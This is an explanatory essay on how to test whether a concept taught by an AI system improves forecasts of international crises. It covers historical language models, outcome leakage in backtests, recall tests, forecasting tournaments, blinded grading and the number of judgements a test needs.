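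None of these three models suits the Cuban missile crisis, since the training data for TypewriterLM and talkie ends before nuclear weapons existed, and the data for Lüshi-1840 ends even earlier. Researchers in finance have built models with yearly cutoffs, but these start too late. The cutoffs in *DatedGPT* (2026), for example, run from 2013 to 2024. Luo and colleagues mention a family of models trained on American newspapers with cutoffs from 1900 to 1963, which would include the right period. But those models have only 110 million parameters and are built to fill in missing words, so the learner couldn't discuss Khrushchev's options with one.

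### Too weak to teach

A historical model would be an attractive source of concepts, because if it really contained no information from after 1930, its concepts could not be summaries of how the Cold War crises ended. But existing historical models are far too weak to be likely sources of new strategic ideas. On a set of hard school science questions, where guessing typically gets 25 per cent, TypewriterLM got 27.9 per cent right, while Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, got 51.6 per cent.

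Part of the gap comes from the modern wording of the tests. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of everyday common sense in the prose of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36 to 40 per cent while Qwen's fell from 66 to 54. For a closer comparison, Levine and colleagues trained a model with talkie's design on modern web text. Talkie did worse on average than this model, even after they removed questions that would make no sense in 1930. The two models were similar on basic language and number tasks. Scanning errors probably explain some of the difference. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions.

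Larger models will help. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Models with recent cutoffs can already be trained on that much text. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reports date-limited models of up to 4 billion parameters whose language comprehension approaches that of LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta. These models are still far behind the systems that people would ask for a new theory of crises.

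### Using a historical model as a control

Weak models can show how well a forecaster can do without knowing the outcomes. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (*Reading or Remembering?*, 2026) gave models the date of a quarter between 2000 and 2024 and asked whether US economic growth had been above or below 2 per cent. They measured success by the AUC, which is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen "above" quarter higher than a randomly chosen "below" one, and is 0.5 for random guessing.

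A model trained only on text up to 2011 scored 0.64, and it still scored 0.60 on the quarters from 2012 onwards, which its training text could not have covered. It seems to have benefited from general expectations about dates and periods. A tester who assumed that a model with no memory of the outcomes would score 0.5 would have mistaken these scores for evidence of memory. On a similar question about interest rates, a set of date-limited models reached 0.79, though on only 31 items.

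Arunkumar and colleagues therefore compared seven modern models with date-limited ones on the same questions. Six of the seven did reliably better than a series of models each trained only on text from before the quarter in question. But most of the modern models were also larger. None of them did reliably better than a small model trained on text up to 2024, which could have included all the answers, after correction for the number of comparisons. The results show memory of growth in general, but not how much more the larger models remember than the small one.

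Testers of a strategic concept could run TypewriterLM on the same case files as the learner's modern assistant. If the modern model did much better, they couldn't tell whether memory of the outcomes or greater ability was responsible. A surprisingly good score from TypewriterLM would be easier to interpret, because it would suggest that the files reveal the outcomes or that the cases have a pattern anyone could guess.

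A historical model could also stand in for the learner. Testers would give it a written definition of the concept, have it forecast the outcomes of disputes from after its cutoff, and compare those forecasts with the ones it makes without the definition. Unlike a person, it can start afresh for every case. If the definition improved its forecasts, and neither the definition nor the files revealed the outcomes, that would be good evidence that the concept is real. A lack of improvement would mean little with current models. Luo and colleagues tested historical models on simple instructions that a program can check, and talkie followed only about 23 per cent of them, so it may be unable to apply a concept at all.

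### Cases the learner doesn't know

A human learner can work on cases whose endings she never learned, even though her memory can't be limited to 1913. Pastcasting, a website for practising forecasting, uses questions that have already been settled on Metaculus and a similar site, Good Judgment Open. The user gets an as-of date, researches the subject with a search engine limited to pages from before that date, and enters a probability, and the site immediately shows the outcome. Because pages can change after publication, the site can also look up copies that the Internet Archive had saved by the as-of date. This check is slow, so some users rely on unchecked search results.

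Pastcasting scores users against the crowd that forecast the question at the time:

score = ln(user's probability for what happened) − ln(crowd's probability for what happened)

If the crowd gave an event a 0.6 chance and the user gives it 0.8, the user scores about 0.29 if the event happened and −0.69 if it didn't. The crowd's forecasts were made before the outcome existed, so they provide a baseline free of hindsight.

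Users who already know an answer can press a button to skip the question, and the site planned to show widely known questions less often. The developers acknowledge that they depend on users' honesty, since nothing stops someone from pretending not to know. Honest users have run into leaks too. One looked at 30 questions and found that the descriptions of two gave the result. Another made wrong starting estimates because they remembered an event that had happened after the question's deadline. Knowledge of later events can therefore lower a score as well as raise it.

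In a test with two groups, skipping could also make the comparison unfair. People are more likely to remember dramatic endings, so the cases they answer will include a larger share of disputes that faded away. If the lesson included a lot of history, the trained group might skip different cases from the other group. Testers should compare the groups on the same cases and publish how many each group skipped.

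Newly declassified papers offer cases that even a historian may not know. For example, an archive might release the minutes of a meeting at which a cabinet chose between two secret replies to an ultimatum. The outcome of the dispute may be well known, but if the minutes are the only record of that choice, a learner can't have read about it before their release. Neither can a model whose training cutoff came before the release. The question has to be about something that only the new papers reveal, since memoirs and later events may have given away the rest. Few such cases will be available, and the officials who choose what to release know how events turned out, which may influence their selection.

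When an obscure case has been public for longer, testers need to know whether the model's training text covered it. Researchers have devised scores meant to detect this from the probabilities the model assigns to a document's least likely words. Arunkumar and colleagues tried two of these scores on documents from the US Federal Reserve, but the scores mostly separated documents by period and type, regardless of whether the model had been trained on them. Exact search worked better. Using a searchable index of the training text of OLMo-2, an open model, they found that the Federal Reserve documents in it stopped in November 2022, about a year before the model's stated cutoff.

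Testers who want to use an obscure border dispute could choose a model whose training data is searchable, then search it for the people and places involved and for sentences from the case file. They can't do this with most leading commercial models.

### Cases settled after the model's cutoff

If a dispute ended after a model's training cutoff, the training data can't contain the outcome, however famous the dispute became. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) calls questions about such events clean. Testers should leave several months between the stated cutoff and the end of the dispute, because stated cutoffs are approximate. They also need to include more recent background in the case file, such as a new government or a change of policy, because the training data won't cover it.

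The learner may still have followed a recent crisis in the news, so the best cases ended after the model's training cutoff and got little attention where she lives.

Writing enough good questions by hand takes a long time. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used language models with web search to write them. They started from 2,000 news articles and 500 forecasts about companies. The models drafted 14,073 questions, of which 1,499 remained after further checks for clarity and quality and then the removal of duplicates. They did this in late September and early October 2025, using questions about events due between mid-October and the end of December. Other models looked up the answers in January 2026.

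The models wrote these questions before the outcomes existed, so the wording couldn't contain the kind of hindsight that Paleka and colleagues found in questions based on later news reports. The quality was fairly good. A forecaster checked 100 of the answers by hand and found two wrong ones, plus two questions that the system should have cancelled. Outside experts accepted about three-quarters of a sample of 149 questions. (The paper gives the number accepted as 122, but its percentages and total fit 112.)

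About 23 per cent of the questions concerned international security and diplomacy, the war in Gaza or Iran's nuclear programme, which makes the set relevant to strategy. But 121 of them were about Gaza diplomacy, and a single ceasefire or breakdown could settle many of those at once. Bosse and colleagues checked that questions on the same topic weren't near-copies, but that doesn't make the outcomes independent. About 71 per cent of the answers were "no". Someone who knew only that and always gave "yes" a probability of 0.29 would have a Brier score of about 0.21, compared with 0.134 for the best model they tested.

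The supply of these cases shrinks whenever developers release a model with a later cutoff, and an archive of thousands of old cases can't replenish it. Questions settled in December 2025 can be used to test a model whose training data ended in summer 2025, but not its successor trained on text up to mid-2026. Suppose that 20 suitable disputes end each year and the newest model's cutoff was nine months ago. If the first three months after the cutoff are excluded as a safety margin, only about ten disputes remain, and the next model's training data may cover all of them.

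Once a concept has been written down, the number of cases that could test it grows over time. If a model proposed the concept in January 2025 and nobody has changed the wording since, no later outcome can have influenced it, and every dispute that began and ended after that date is a possible test case. The testers would have to keep newer models out of the test, as assistants or graders, and find learners who don't know the results. Keeping a dated copy of each concept takes almost no effort.

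### Forecasting before anyone knows

In a prospective test, the learner records her predictions before the event. The outcome doesn't exist yet, so it can't influence her, the model or the author of the case file, and the case can include real names and numbers. An AI assistant may still do the reasoning for her.

The nearest precedent in world politics is the Good Judgment Project, which Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and others ran for a series of forecasting tournaments from 2011 to 2015. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored the tournaments. More than two thousand volunteers took part in the first year. They gave probabilities for events such as elections, treaties and military clashes, and could revise them until each question closed. The tournaments included about 200 questions in the first two years and roughly 500 over all four.

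The project randomly assigned forecasters to receive a short lesson or none. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers et al., 2014) describes the first lessons. One, on probability, taught people to start from how often similar events have happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence. Another taught people to imagine different scenarios and map them with decision trees. Forecasters given the probability lesson did better than those given the scenario lesson. Both groups had a lesson, so the extra attention of being taught can't easily explain the difference.

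*Developing Expert Political Judgment*, a 2016 paper by Welton Chang and colleagues, reported results from all four years. By then the lesson had grown into ten principles with the acronym CHAMPS KNOW. The first six cover methods such as finding comparison classes, updating forecasts and reviewing past mistakes. The last four are closer to strategy, and include knowing who holds power and how institutions normally behave. The training took less than an hour. Across the four years, the trained forecasters' Brier scores were consistently better than those of the untrained group, by 6 to 11 per cent.

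This is strong evidence that people can quickly learn general ideas about forecasting and apply them to real political events. It doesn't show which ideas helped, because everyone in the later training groups learned the whole list. The ideas were also familiar advice written by psychologists. A new concept from an AI system would need its own test, ideally with a comparison lesson of the same length.

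The best-known training in the field improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent, which would be 0.012 to 0.022 if an untrained group averaged 0.20. The ordinary drift towards a known outcome that Fischhoff measured would improve an undecided person's score by about 0.08, roughly four to seven times as much. A backtest would therefore have to eliminate nearly all of the leakage before it could detect an effect as large as the training's.

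### Delay and short horizons

Prospective tests are slow. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) notes that a developer who changes an AI forecaster's prompt today learns from a live tournament only months later whether the change helped. The company therefore does most of its development on 1,907 settled questions with stored web pages, where one run takes hours and costs about $2,000. The company still treats live tournaments as the final test, partly because a team that keeps adjusting a system to the same old questions can overfit to them. Testers of a concept could likewise reject weak concepts on past cases and test the rest on live questions.

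They would need a lot of live questions. FutureSearch compared two of its systems on 1,810 questions and found a difference in score of 0.010, with a margin of error of about 0.003 either way. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so with 100 questions it would be about

0.003 × √(1,810 / 100) ≈ 0.013

That is about the size of the smaller of the two training effects above. The figure comes from AI systems whose forecasts resemble each other, and groups of people could need more or fewer questions. A test with 20 crises would almost certainly be too small.

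The need for quick answers also limits which concepts testers can examine. Bosse and colleagues' questions closed within about three months, and most of those in the Good Judgment Project closed within a year. That is long enough to test a concept about whether a leader will back down in a crisis, but not the claim that alliances weaken once their members stop fearing the same enemy, which might take 30 years to prove right or wrong. Testers could ask about early signs, such as cuts in joint exercises next year, but a concept that holds over the long run can still be wrong about the first year.

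Historical models could be used to test claims about decades without waiting decades for the results. Testers could ask a model with a training cutoff of 1913 or 1930 how an alliance would develop over the following 30 years, with and without the concept, and check the answers against what happened. Nobody seems to have done this with a taught concept. Levine and colleagues took a first step by measuring talkie's surprise at descriptions of nearly 5,000 dated events. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Measuring surprise at a description is still far from testing a forecast, and talkie's knowledge of the Second World War and the division of Germany would compromise many questions about European alliances.

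## Separating the concept's effect from leaked knowledge

Clean cases are scarce and live questions take months to settle, so testers will often have to use cases whose outcomes may have leaked. They can try to estimate how much of a score comes from leakage and correct for it. Researchers have developed methods for this with language models, and much of the reasoning also applies to people.

### Why the usual check fails

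The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions settled before and after its training cutoff. If the model does much better on the earlier ones, testers conclude that it remembers the answers. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zeyu Zhang and Bradly Stadie, August 2026) showed that a model can show this gap even when it has no answers to remember.

They gave five leading models only questions settled at least 30 days after each model's documented cutoff. They then measured how far each model's forecast, P, improved on a forecast, c, that a crowd had made before the outcome:

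score = (c − outcome)² − (P − outcome)²

When each model's questions were split at the median date, four of the five models did reliably better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. An auditor using the usual check would have flagged all four.

The likely explanation is that models legitimately know more about times near their cutoff, which Zhang and Stadie call recency. For example, a model asked whether a coalition government will survive the month probably knows which parties are in the coalition if its training ended six weeks ago, but a year later it may not know who is prime minister.

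The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had the latest cutoff, so its questions covered only about five months. When Zhang and Stadie tested all five models on that period, the gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017. The size of the gap therefore seems to depend mostly on how long a period the questions cover.

This weakens some of the evidence against simulated ignorance. In Li and colleagues' study, recency may explain part of the models' advantage of about 0.13 on earlier questions. The study used human forecasts to check the questions' difficulty, but these couldn't reveal a recency effect because people don't have training cutoffs. Recency is a poor explanation for the other main finding, that each model's scores worsened abruptly at its own cutoff.

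Adding more questions doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a model's average Brier score on the earlier questions is 0.15. Without leakage, it might have scored 0.15, 0.25 or, in principle, anything up to 1, and the recorded forecasts would look the same in every case. A larger test measures the 0.15 more precisely, but not how much leakage lowered it. Comparing it with the score on later questions doesn't measure this either, because recency may have changed the score without leakage by any amount. For the same reason, equal scores before and after the cutoff don't prove that a backtest is free of leakage. Testers therefore need some information from outside the backtest.

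### What a partial leak is worth

A simple formula shows how much a leak can improve a score. Let H be the forecast that someone would make honestly and Y the outcome, 1 or 0. Suppose leaked knowledge moves the forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth:

P = (1 − w)H + wY

Subtracting Y from both sides gives the remaining error, and squaring it gives the Brier score:

P − Y = (1 − w)(H − Y)

(P − Y)² = (1 − w)²(H − Y)²

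The Brier score therefore falls by the fraction 1 − (1 − w)², which equals w(2 − w).

If a forecast made without leaked knowledge gives a probability of 0.4 to an event that happened, its Brier score is (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. With w = 0.5, the forecast moves halfway to 1, which is 0.7, and the score falls to (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. This is 75 per cent of the improvement that complete knowledge of the outcome would give. With w = 0.3, the improvement is still 51 per cent of that maximum.

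The formula also applies to people. For someone who would otherwise give a probability of 0.5, the 9.2-point drift that Fischhoff measured corresponds to a w of about 0.18, which lowers their Brier score by a third.

Leakage improves the score most when the honest forecast would have been badly wrong. If someone would honestly have given 0.9 to an event that happened, half a leak improves the score by only 0.0075, compared with 0.27 in the example above. Leakage therefore matters most in cases with surprising endings, where a good concept also has the most to add to common sense.

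The formula assumes that leaked knowledge always points towards the truth, but a model's memories can be wrong. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, asked four leading models about 1,300 settled questions from a prediction market. Each model had to say whether it recognised the event, give the result if it remembered it, and list at least two details. The models tended to forecast worst where they had recalled the wrong results for similar past questions, worse even than where they had no memory of those questions. This is only a correlation, and for questions still open the researchers had to measure error by the distance from the market price.

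### A jump at the cutoff or a clean comparison model

Zhang and Stadie propose two ways to estimate leakage, one of which is to look for a sudden jump in error at the training cutoff. The benefit of recent information should fade gradually, but direct knowledge of outcomes should stop at the cutoff. If a model's average Brier score is 0.15 just before the cutoff and 0.20 just after it, the estimated leakage is 0.05.

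This works only if the testers know the cutoff fairly exactly and nothing else that affects the scores changes suddenly on that date. The estimate also applies only to questions settled near the cutoff. Even there it may be too low, because the training data will contain little text about events just before the cutoff. Some outcomes after the cutoff are also almost decided beforehand, such as an election with decisive polls, so the model can do well on them without any leak.

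The other method uses a clean comparison model, whose training ended before any of the test questions were settled. It can't know the outcomes, but its knowledge also becomes outdated, so its decline over time measures recency alone:

leakage = rise in the tested model's error − rise in the comparison model's error

If the tested model's Brier score rises by 0.08 between the earlier and later questions, and the comparison model's rises by 0.05, the estimated leakage is 0.03. Testers would add this to the measured score on the earlier questions, so a score of 0.15 would become 0.18.

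The comparison model can be better or worse than the tested model overall, but its performance without leakage must change by the same amount over time. A weak model may make so little use of recent knowledge that its performance hardly declines, and the calculation then counts the tested model's benefit from recent knowledge as leakage. When Zhang and Stadie tested a Qwen3.5 model against GPT-5, which they chose because its performance followed a similar pattern, they found no reliable leakage. When they substituted the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, the leakage estimate rose to 0.055.

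Neither method works for the Cuban missile crisis. It happened decades before any modern model's cutoff, so there is no jump to look for near the cutoff, and models trained only on text from before the crisis are too weak for a fair comparison. Both methods work better for recent disputes that ended on either side of a cutoff.

### Planting a leak on purpose

To test their methods, Zhang and Stadie created a leak of known size. They further trained two copies of a Qwen3.5 model, each on 95 million tokens that included news-style articles about forecasting questions. The first copy's articles stated the outcomes, while the second's were matched articles that left them out. Both copies therefore gained the same recent background, but only the first learned the outcomes.

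The experiment used 988 questions settled before an artificial cutoff of April 2026. The researchers randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 articles. With no articles, the leaky copy had no advantage. One article per question improved its Brier score by about 0.01, 16 articles by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063.

They also checked the formula by estimating w from how far the leaky copy's probabilities had moved, which gave 0.33 with 16 articles and 0.42 with 64. They then predicted the improvement for questions at five levels of difficulty. The prediction fell within the margin of error at four levels with 16 articles and at three with 64. The largest miss was on the hardest questions, where the model had absorbed less of the leak than the formula assumed. Even so, with 64 articles the improvement was 0.128 on the hardest fifth of questions and only 0.010 on the easiest.

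The jump method detected the leak but overestimated its effect. The leaky copy's scores jumped by 0.052 at the artificial cutoff, compared with 0.012 for the clean copy, and there was no reliable jump at a date 120 days earlier. The true improvement from the leak averaged only 0.024 per question.

Part of the excess arose because 83 per cent of the planted outcomes were "no", so the leaky copy learned to favour "no" in general. It lowered its probability of "yes" by nine or ten percentage points even on questions that no article had covered. This barely worsened its Brier score before the cutoff, when fewer than one answer in five was "yes". After the cutoff, when more than a third of answers were "yes", the lower probabilities worsened the score by 0.028. The jump method can't distinguish worse scores after the cutoff from better scores before it.

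Zhang and Stadie then looked for jumps in four current models. Using other companies' models for comparison, they found no reliable jump at any model's own cutoff. But when they compared GPT-5.5's forecasts with those that earlier OpenAI models had made before the outcomes existed, they found a jump of 0.078, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.057 to 0.124. This is fairly good evidence of some leakage, but only 60 of the questions came from before the cutoff, and the jump may include side effects like the one in the experiment.

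The negative results are weak evidence that the other models were free of leakage. The tests could reliably detect only jumps of about 0.05 to 0.11, while the best-known forecasting training improves people's Brier scores by roughly 0.01 to 0.02. Leakage could have several times the effect of a good lesson and still go undetected.

Arunkumar and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tested whether models with later training data made better forecasts of US economic growth. The differences they found were a few per cent of the typical error, but their test could reliably detect only differences of about 9 to 13 per cent or more. They recommend directly measuring what a model remembers instead.

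### Asking for the outcome without the case

A recall test does this by asking for the outcome and leaving out the case file. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave the model Llama 3.3 a company's name and a date and asked whether its share price had gone up or down that day. The model could answer "up", "down" or "unknown". Gao and colleagues took the probabilities it assigned to the first two answers and added them:

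recall = P(up) + P(down)

A value near 1 means the model gives a definite answer, and a value near 0 means it responds that it doesn't know. In July 2020 the US government announced a large loan to Kodak, the photography company, to make drug ingredients, and Kodak's shares soared the next day. Given only the company's name and the date, the model assigned "up" a probability of about 0.9999.

Remembering an outcome doesn't prove that the model used it in a forecast, so Gao and colleagues also had the model rate 91,357 news headlines from 2012 to 2023 as good, neutral or bad for a company's shares. They then fitted this equation to the next day's returns:

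return = b₁ × rating + b₂ × recall + b₃ × (rating × recall) + other factors

The estimate of b₃ was positive, which means the ratings predicted returns more strongly for the days that the model remembers. Raising the rating by one step, such as from neutral to good, was associated with a return 0.14 percentage points higher when recall was 0 and 0.30 percentage points higher when recall was 1. A second test, which predicted companies' investment from their earnings calls, showed the same pattern less clearly.

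The test can indicate that leakage occurred, but not how much. The result could also arise without leakage, because the days a model remembers tend to be dramatic, and good news may be followed by larger price rises on such days anyway. Gao and colleagues repeated the analysis for 2024, after the model's cutoff, and the pattern was no longer reliable. But recall was almost zero throughout 2024, so there were no remembered days to compare with the others. The ratings still predicted returns that year, so at least some of the model's skill was real.

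The slides for *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) report average recall of 0.88 for 2020, 0.18 for 2022 and only 0.016 for 2023, although the model's stated cutoff was December 2023. A search for a jump at the cutoff would probably find nothing, even though recall for 2020 is very high.

In a test of strategy, testers could ask a model, "In the dispute between these two governments in 1924, did the first one withdraw?" and allow "unknown" as an answer. If the concept improved the model's forecasts only for disputes whose outcomes it could already recall, that would suggest the improvement came from leaked knowledge. Testers should also include some invented disputes, because a model that gives an outcome for one of these must be guessing.

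### Three groups of learners

Nobody seems to have used these methods on people who learned a concept from an AI system. The design that follows is an inference from the work on models and from Fischhoff's experiments.

The testers randomly assign learners to three groups. One group learns the AI-taught concept, that a leader backs down when given a way to claim success at home. Another learns a plausible but false concept, for example that a leader backs down when facing a rival who is new in office. The third gets no lesson. The false concept also seems to explain why Khrushchev backed down in the Cuban missile crisis, since Kennedy had been president for less than two years.

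The two lessons should be equally long and convincing and use the same historical examples. Both concepts should predict withdrawal in the same number of test cases, so that neither group gains by expecting the more common outcome. Before the test, the testers should use a separate set of disputes to check that the false concept predicts outcomes no better than chance. If it did better, the comparison would make the AI-taught concept look less useful than it is.

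All three groups then forecast the same cases, only some of which have endings they know. The Brier scores below are invented. The scores for known endings come from the formula, with w set at 0.2 for people who had no lesson and 0.3 for people who had either lesson, on the assumption that any explanation makes a known ending seem more natural.

| Group | Endings unknown | Endings known |
|---|---|---|
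| No lesson | 0.240 | 0.154 |
| False concept | 0.230 | 0.113 |
| AI-taught concept | 0.200 | 0.098 |

Comparing the two taught groups on cases with unknown endings isolates the concept's effect, a benefit of 0.03. Comparing the AI-taught group with people who had no lesson gives a larger benefit, 0.04, because in this example any lesson helps a little, perhaps by making people think harder.

On cases with known endings, the same comparisons can overstate or understate the concept's effect. The AI-taught group beats the group with no lesson by 0.056, which is too much because hindsight affected its members more. It beats the false-concept group by only 0.015, which is too little because, when two groups have the same w, leakage multiplies both scores by the same fraction and so shrinks the difference between them. A backtest on famous cases can therefore hide the value of a real concept or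 exaggerate the value of an empty one.

The group with no lesson is still necessary. A false concept might make people do worse than they would with no lesson, and a useless AI-taught concept would then look good by comparison. The testers can rule this out if the false-concept group does about as well as the group with no lesson.

Famous disputes also differ from obscure ones in ways that have nothing to do with memory. To avoid this problem, testers could use only obscure disputes and tell a random half of each group how they ended, with instructions to answer as if they didn't know. The same dispute would then provide both kinds of forecast, and the testers could calculate w for each group:

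w = (average forecast when told − average forecast when not told) / (outcome − average forecast when not told)

Telling some people the outcome is the human version of planting a leak. If a dispute ended in withdrawal, and the averages were 0.65 for those who knew this and 0.50 for those who didn't, w would be 0.15 / 0.50 = 0.3. A higher w in the AI-taught group than in the group with no lesson would be direct evidence that learning the concept makes hindsight bias worse.

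### When the lesson gives away outcomes

Random assignment makes the groups similar before the lesson, but the lesson itself can leak knowledge to one group. For example, the AI system might teach the concept with a story about Berlin and mention that Khrushchev "had already retreated over Cuba". Learners in that group who had forgotten how the missile crisis ended would be reminded, but learners in the other groups would not.

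In the table, this could raise the AI-taught group's w on known cases from 0.3 to 0.5. Its Brier score would improve from 0.098 to 0.050, and its lead over the false-concept group would grow from 0.015 to 0.063, about twice the concept's real benefit. The distortion could be worse on unfamiliar cases, because the lesson would have revealed the ending to only one group.

A lesson can also favour one kind of outcome without mentioning any test case, as the planted articles did when most of their answers were "no". If nearly all the examples end in withdrawal, learners may raise every forecast of withdrawal from 0.5 to 0.6. If 80 per cent of the test cases also ended in withdrawal, their average Brier score would improve from 0.25 to 0.20, even though they had learned nothing about leaders or success at home. If only half of the cases ended that way, the score would worsen slightly to 0.26.

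Using the same examples in both lessons protects against this, because both taught groups pick up the same expectation. Using pairs of cases in which exactly one ended in withdrawal also protects against it. Neither precaution is enough if the AI system adapts the lesson to each learner, because it may bring up new examples. The testers should keep every conversation and search it for the people, places and dates in the test cases. They could instead give everyone an identical written lesson, but that would be a less realistic test of learning from an AI system.

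### Recall questions and blind graders

After recording all their forecasts, learners should answer recall questions about the real disputes. Like the recall test for models, these questions could give only the names and date and allow "don't know" as an answer. It also helps to ask for specific details, as Bhaskara and colleagues did, because someone who remembers that a dispute ended at a conference in Geneva is less likely to be guessing.

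By this point learners have read the case files and made predictions, so someone who has just forecast a withdrawal may think she remembers one. Testers can estimate how common real knowledge is by asking the same questions of similar people who haven't seen the files. As with models, a few invented disputes would show how often people claim to remember something that never happened.

If the AI-taught group recognises a dispute more often than the other groups do, the testers should drop that dispute for everyone, so that all groups are judged on the same cases.

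Probabilities can be scored mechanically, but someone has to judge written answers, such as an explanation of what Khrushchev could present as a success. Graders shouldn't know which group a learner was in. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a systematic review of medical trials, pooled three studies that compared blinded and unblinded assessors within the same trials, and concluded that unblinded assessors probably make treatments look more beneficial than they are. According to *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions*, this bias can be unconscious and often favours the new treatment.

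Hiding the group labels may not be enough to blind the graders, because a learner who writes "a way to claim success at home" reveals which lesson she had. The testers could replace such phrases with neutral wording before grading, then ask the graders to guess each learner's group. If they guess much better than chance, the blinding has failed. Graders also shouldn't know how the disputes ended, or they may give higher marks to reasoning that led to the right answer.

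### How many judgements the test needs

Suppose learners with the false concept put 60 per cent of cases on the right side of 0.5, and the testers want to detect an improvement to 75 per cent. They accept a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference in either direction when none exists, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. The standard formula for the number of independent judgements in each group is

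n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.60, p₂ is 0.75 and p̄ is their average, 0.675. The result is about 152 judgements per group, or 456 for all three. To detect a smaller improvement, from 60 to 65 per cent, the testers would need about 1,470 per group.

Comparing the concept's benefit on known and unknown cases also takes more data, since each benefit has its own margin of error. The testers would need about 300 judgements from each taught group on each kind of case to detect a 15-point difference between the two benefits.

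These numbers assume that every judgement is independent, which isn't true when many people judge the same few cases. If a case file happens to be misleading, most of its readers will make the same mistake. A common approximation for the number of independent judgements is

effective number = km / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where k is the number of cases, m is the number of people in the group who judge each case, and r measures how similar judgements of the same case are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 20 cases, 15 people per case and r = 0.2, the group makes 300 judgements, but they are worth only about 79 independent ones.

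Recruiting more people has a limited effect, because with 20 cases the effective number cannot exceed 20 / 0.2 = 100, well short of 152. Twenty cases are enough to weed out most worthless rules, but under these assumptions they are too few to reliably detect even a fairly large benefit from a lesson. With 40 cases and 15 people per case, the effective number would be about 158. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* makes the same point about psychology experiments, where researchers who repeat a study often need more test materials as well as enough people.

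The value of 0.2 is illustrative, and testers would need a pilot study to estimate the real one. If all the groups judge the same cases, differences in difficulty partly cancel out, so testers may need fewer cases than this calculation suggests. The differences won't cancel completely, because a concept helps more with some disputes than with others. Each learner also judges several cases, and a good forecaster will tend to do well on all of them, so the analysis has to allow for similarities between judgments by the same person as well as between judgments of the same case.
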